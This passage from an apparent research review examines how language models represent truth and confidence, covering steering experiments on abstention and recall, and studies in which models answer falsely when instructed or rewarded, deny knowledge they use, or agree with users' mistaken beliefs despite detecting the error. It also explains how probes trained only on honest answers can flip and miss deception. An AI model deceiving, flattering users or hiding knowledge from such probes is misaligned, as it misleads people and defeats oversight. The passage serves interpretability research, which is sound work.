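The helpful directions also had almost no effect when the model already favoured the wrong answer. They worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, without making the correct one more likely. They would therefore rarely have changed the answer the model wrote. The wrong answers came from other questions, so they were easier to reject than the model's own mistakes.

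### Whether to answer at all

Declining to answer is a separate decision, and internal signals influence it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a four-option test. They measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers, then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. Confidence in the first test predicted abstention in the second much better than question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

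To test causation, researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the direction could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

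Between the two extremes of steering, the share of all questions the model answered correctly rose from about 20% to 50%, while the share it answered incorrectly rose from about 14% to 43%. Steering mainly made the model answer more often, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstention to the real options. This figure is partly circular because the model picks the option with the highest probability, so a large enough shift changes the choice by definition. The steering direction may also include a preference for the abstention option itself, because they built it from the margin between the best answer and abstention.

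Sadeghi and Becker found a similar separation when models answered PopQA questions in their own words. They steered three models towards "unknown" and compared uncertain errors, which the model rarely repeated when asked again, with confident errors, which it gave almost every time. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 on confident ones. Steering along random directions with the same side effect raised abstention on uncertain errors by 1 to 9 points.

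Steering rarely corrected mistakes. On questions where the model's usual answer was wrong but at least one of five samples was right, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of answers in the three models. Steering along random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Writing a fact from memory

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct freely written answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. For each of seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, they found a direction that distinguished questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. They added this direction to one hidden state, just before the answer, at six strengths. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

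This is weak evidence against a causal truth representation. The probes had AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five largest models, the probability of the written answer predicted errors better than the probes did. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that adding the direction at one layer and position may have been the wrong intervention. Most importantly, their direction tracked whether the model was likely to answer correctly, not which answer was true. Adding it might make later layers process a hard question like an easy one without giving them the correct name.

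*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows that a single direction can help a model retrieve different facts. The models in the study had learned facts, such as capitals, but could not produce them when the prompt asked for them in a list. Adding the same direction for every fact raised the share of exact answers from 0% to 92.1%. That direction could not itself specify the answer, since it was the same whether the answer was "Paris" or "Warsaw".

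The researchers also had a fuller vector that restored the answers, but removing the shared direction from it reduced accuracy to 1.0%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed at 94.4% after the same removal, so other components could also support recall in that model. This is strong causal evidence about freely generated facts, but the direction concerns how to retrieve an answer, not whether a claim is true. The same direction worked for different kinds of fact and several forms of request.

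*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares a refusal direction with a direction for correct answers. For questions that had been answered wrongly, pushing towards refusal made nearly all replies begin with refusal words, though only a third ended as refusals. Pushing towards correctness had similar effects to pushing away from it, and the few answers that changed came from the same borderline questions. If the correctness direction had supplied knowledge, pushing in opposite directions should have had different effects.

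Park and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a small test of free answers. They applied KAPPA at every token while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote its answers, using subspaces from multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%, a net gain of at most about 20 answers out of some 800. However, TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, which may require less recall than naming the maker of a bus.

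None of these studies removed a truth representation while a model recalled facts. To test this, researchers would choose facts that the model can both judge and recall, find the truth directions that control its judgments of them, and remove those directions while the model writes its answers. They would then compare the damage with that from removing random directions. The reverse test would add the truth directions on questions like the one about the Volvo B58, to see whether the model writes the answer that the probe ranks first.

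Removing one direction would not be enough to test whether the output depends on the truth representation. Ying and colleagues removed a general truth direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and found another direction that worked. The first five directions all had high accuracy across domains. The ablation would have to continue until new probes failed and the model's true/false judgments were no better than chance. If the model could still recall the facts, its recall would not depend on anything those probes could detect. Ravfogel and colleagues' results suggest this outcome, because their one-layer model recalled facts long before a truth direction appeared.

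## False answers given on instruction or for reward

A model may answer a question correctly in a neutral setting but falsely when instructed to, or after training that rewarded false answers. The idea that models know things they don't say was meant for such cases, since the model can produce the correct answer. These cases also let researchers see what a probe detects when they know why the output is wrong.

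Three things are easily confused: a confident disagreement between a model's answer and a probe of its internal state, a false answer caused by an instruction or a reward, and an intention to mislead. The answer and the probe can disagree confidently even when the model does not intend to mislead.

### What Bob thinks about Sydney

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a wrong rule when it contained "Bob". One task had questions such as "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" Bob's rule counts every city east of Greenwich, including Sydney, as northern, so the model learned to answer "yes".

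The question asks what Bob thinks, and "yes" correctly reports his opinion. A probe that detects where Sydney is should still favour "no". If the query and the probe were both confident, the answer would count as "deception" in Liu and colleagues' scheme, a category they rarely found in their older models. But the model would intend to mislead only if its answer depended on what that answer would lead someone to believe, and neither a query nor a probe measures this.

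Middle-layer probes trained on Alice's questions usually still tracked the correct answer on Bob's questions. Later-layer probes sometimes tracked the model's output instead. The best method, trained only on Alice's easiest questions, reached an average AUC of 0.79 on Bob's hardest ones. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers reached only 0.53 when scored against the correct answers.

There is less evidence about recall. On questions about capitals and authors, the models learned little of Bob's rule from fine-tuning, so there were hardly any false answers to compare with the probe results.

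### Instructed to be dishonest

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same statements with different instructions. They used a neutral prompt to request a verdict of "True" or "False", and another to tell the model that it was a dishonest assistant and should assess the statement incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on simple affirmative statements.

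| Model | Neutral prompt | Dishonest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 15.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 92.2% |

Only two models reversed most of their verdicts, and Mistral-7B largely ignored the instruction. An accuracy far below 50% is evidence that a model used the truth to choose its answers, because a model without that information would be right about half the time. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy of 49.4% doesn't provide this evidence, because a model that gave the same verdict on every statement would score about the same.

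Long and colleagues then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using the hidden state just before the verdict. In Llama, probe accuracy stayed near 50% through the first six layers. The better of two linear methods peaked at 83.6% in layer 17 under an honest prompt and at 80.4% in layer 15 under the dishonest one. In Gemma, the corresponding peaks were 86.1% in layer 26 and 87.1% in layer 24.

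Under the dishonest prompt, these probes had to predict the answer the model was supposed to give, which was always the opposite of the truth. Reversing the sign of such a probe turns it into a truth probe with the same accuracy. The hidden states therefore still separated true statements from false ones, but the results don't show whether the probes detected the truth or the answer the model was about to give. Long and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the results don't show that one direction worked for all three prompts.

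The study also compared sparse autoencoder features across the prompts. In Llama, the average features under the honest and dishonest prompts diverged most sharply between layers 10 and 16. In Gemma, the largest changes were in the middle and later layers. The honest and neutral prompts produced similar features throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in Llama. Some individual features responded almost entirely to one kind of prompt. One in Llama's layer 16 was active mainly under the honest prompt, and one in layer 32 mainly under the dishonest prompt.

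These averages combined true and false statements, so they could not reveal a reversal in how a feature responds to truth. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones under the honest prompt, and the reverse under the dishonest prompt. If half the statements are true, its average is 0.5 under both prompts. The features with the largest shifts were therefore responding to the change of prompt, and the two prompts differed in wording as well as in what they asked for.

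### A truth direction that turns around

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared the truth direction under an honest instruction with the one under an instruction to lie. They calculated each direction as a mean difference, using only the trials in which the model did as instructed.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separated, at right angles in the middle layers, and almost opposite by the later layers. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction and also appeared when the model agreed with a user's mistaken belief.

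Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation, but two fixed signals can produce it if their relative strength changes. Suppose one number in the hidden state represents the truth with strength T and another represents the coming answer with strength A. The truth direction is then proportional to (T, A) under the honest instruction and (T, −A) under the instruction to lie, so their cosine similarity is

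(T² − A²) / (T² + A²)

In an early layer with T = 2 and A = 0, the similarity is 1. It is 0 in a middle layer where both are 2, and −0.8 in a late layer with T = 1 and A = 3. The measured direction reverses even though the model represents the truth the same way throughout.

A correct answer can also produce this reversal if it differs from the one the model would give by default. Yang and colleagues found the reversal when the model had to report whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. On questions that the model usually got wrong without being told to, true and false statements separated less clearly and no well-defined direction emerged. This supports treating ordinary factual errors differently from instructed ones.

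Attention heads in the middle layers appear to carry the instruction. Yang and colleagues replaced the output of a few of these heads during honest runs with their average output from lying runs. The model's answers shifted towards falsehood and the truth direction began to rotate. Replacing random heads had almost no effect. Because the replacement was an average over many runs, it could carry the instruction but probably not whether a particular statement was true. This is consistent with the model computing whether a statement is true and then combining the result with the instruction. Yang and colleagues conclude that the false answers and the rotation share a cause, but not that the rotation produces the answers.

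### A probe that cannot tell truth from compliance

*The Truth Was Never Gone* tests a truth probe trained only in settings where the model is supposed to be truthful. Each prompt gives the value of an "access flag", either 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is rewarded for giving the true value to an ally and the false value to a rival. It replies with a letter, and the code that links letters to values changes every time, so no letter always means "1".

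| User | True value | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

For allies, the true value and the rewarded answer are the same, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels for either target. For rivals, the two are opposites, so any score's AUC for truth and its AUC for the rewarded answer add up to 1. For example, a score that ranks the true values perfectly has an AUC of 1 for truth and 0 for the rewarded answer.

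After reward training, Gemma-2-9B gave the false value to every rival. Its last layer still contained information about the truth on those trials, since probes trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000. Probes trained only on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 on the same hidden states, but that low score did not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

The example with two signals shows how this can happen. When T is 1 and A is 3, a probe trained on allies learns the direction (1, 3). If the true value is 1, a rival's hidden state is (1, −3), which scores 1 − 9 = −8. If the true value is 0, the rival's state scores 8, so the probe ranks the two in the wrong order. The same kind of probe should work in earlier layers, where the answer signal may be weak, and in the results the probe trained on allies did track the truth there and reversed only in later layers.

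The reversal did not occur in two other reward-trained models. These models gave rivals the same value every time, regardless of the flag, and probes trained on allies still detected the truth, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The better mix of labels may not fully explain the success of the probes trained on both groups, because those probes also had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials.

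In eight model pairs from outside the Llama family, the probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.000 both after reward training and under instruction. Both versions in each pair always answered allies truthfully and rivals falsely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was also 0.000 after reward training, but it was at least 0.985 when a prompt told the model to deceive rivals. However, the instructed Llama model gave rivals the false value only 73.5% of the time.

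These results concern a value written in the prompt rather than a fact recalled from memory. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the flag by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both groups performed at chance through layer 16 and perfectly from layer 24, so the probe wasn't just detecting a copied number. But Gemma was following an instruction in this version, and it answered rivals falsely only 54.5% of the time. Three attempts at reward training failed to produce a reliable ally-rival strategy for this version.

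### Readable but hard to steer with

Steering along the direction found with both groups hardly affected the reward-trained Gemma model. Pushes of up to 1.35 times the hidden state's typical length made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the null result also holds for stronger pushes than the weak ones discussed earlier.

Pushing the hidden state along a direction did change other models' answers. In an instructed version of Gemma, the share of truthful answers to rivals when the flag was 1 ranged from 37% to 52% with the same direction. With the direction learned from allies, it ranged from 16% to 93%. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B model, the direction learned from both groups raised that share from zero to 57%, but only when the push was more than twice the hidden state's typical length.

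The better probe usually gave the weaker direction for steering, as in Sadeghi and Becker's study. This would make sense here if later layers use only the answer signal. Ablation couldn't test this explanation, because new probes could still recover the flag after the researchers removed the direction. But the reward-trained Gemma model must have used the flag's true value at some point, because otherwise it could not have been wrong every time.

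A model's other answers can also show that it still uses a fact it denies. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use certain knowledge but deny having it when asked directly. One model wrote replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover such knowledge was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue. This worked without a probe, which shows that the knowledge could still reach the output.

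### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A user's mistaken belief can have much the same effect as an instruction to answer falsely. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the attention heads that respond most to false statements with those that respond most to a user's false belief. Across 12 models, a median of 67% of the top heads were in both groups. When the shared heads were set to zero in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy on isolated statements went from 69% to 70%.

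Pandey infers that models detect the error and agree anyway, and uses "lying" without making a claim about intent. The ablation suggests that these heads normally help the model resist a false belief. But if the model can judge isolated statements without them, then either resisting a user and judging a claim depend on partly different components, or the network has spare copies of the information. The same test on Qwen3-8B provides little evidence about this, because the model's accuracy was 50% both before and after the ablation.

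### Suppression or another pathway

If a model is suppressing a correct answer, the query and the probe should give opposite answers, each with high confidence. Liu and colleagues categorize this as "deception". The probe must also work in both truthful and untruthful settings, because one trained only on compliant answers may flip when the output does and hide the disagreement.

The correct answer should also return when researchers remove the instruction and leave the question unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B passes this test on simple statements, with 97.3% correct under the neutral prompt. The Volvo B58 question does not fit this pattern, because Gemma answered "BMW" without any instruction to be wrong. For false answers learned through reward, the equivalent test is to change the cue, such as by replacing "rival" with "ally".

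A model may use a different pathway for false answers even if it can go back to giving correct ones. Mallen and colleagues' models can answer correctly again when "Alice" replaces "Bob" in the prompt, but their answer about Sydney for "Bob" could come from the city's longitude without using its latitude. If a model instead produces false answers by reversing its own verdicts, it should be right about the statements it normally gets wrong.

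Llama's accuracy roughly fits such a reversal. On a large set of varied factual statements, it was right 74.9% of the time under the neutral prompt, so reversing every verdict would leave 25.1% correct. Under the dishonest prompt, it was right 36.3% of the time, which could happen if it reversed most verdicts but sometimes didn't follow the instruction. Comparing the verdicts statement by statement would show whether the statements it got right under the dishonest prompt were the ones it got wrong under the neutral prompt.
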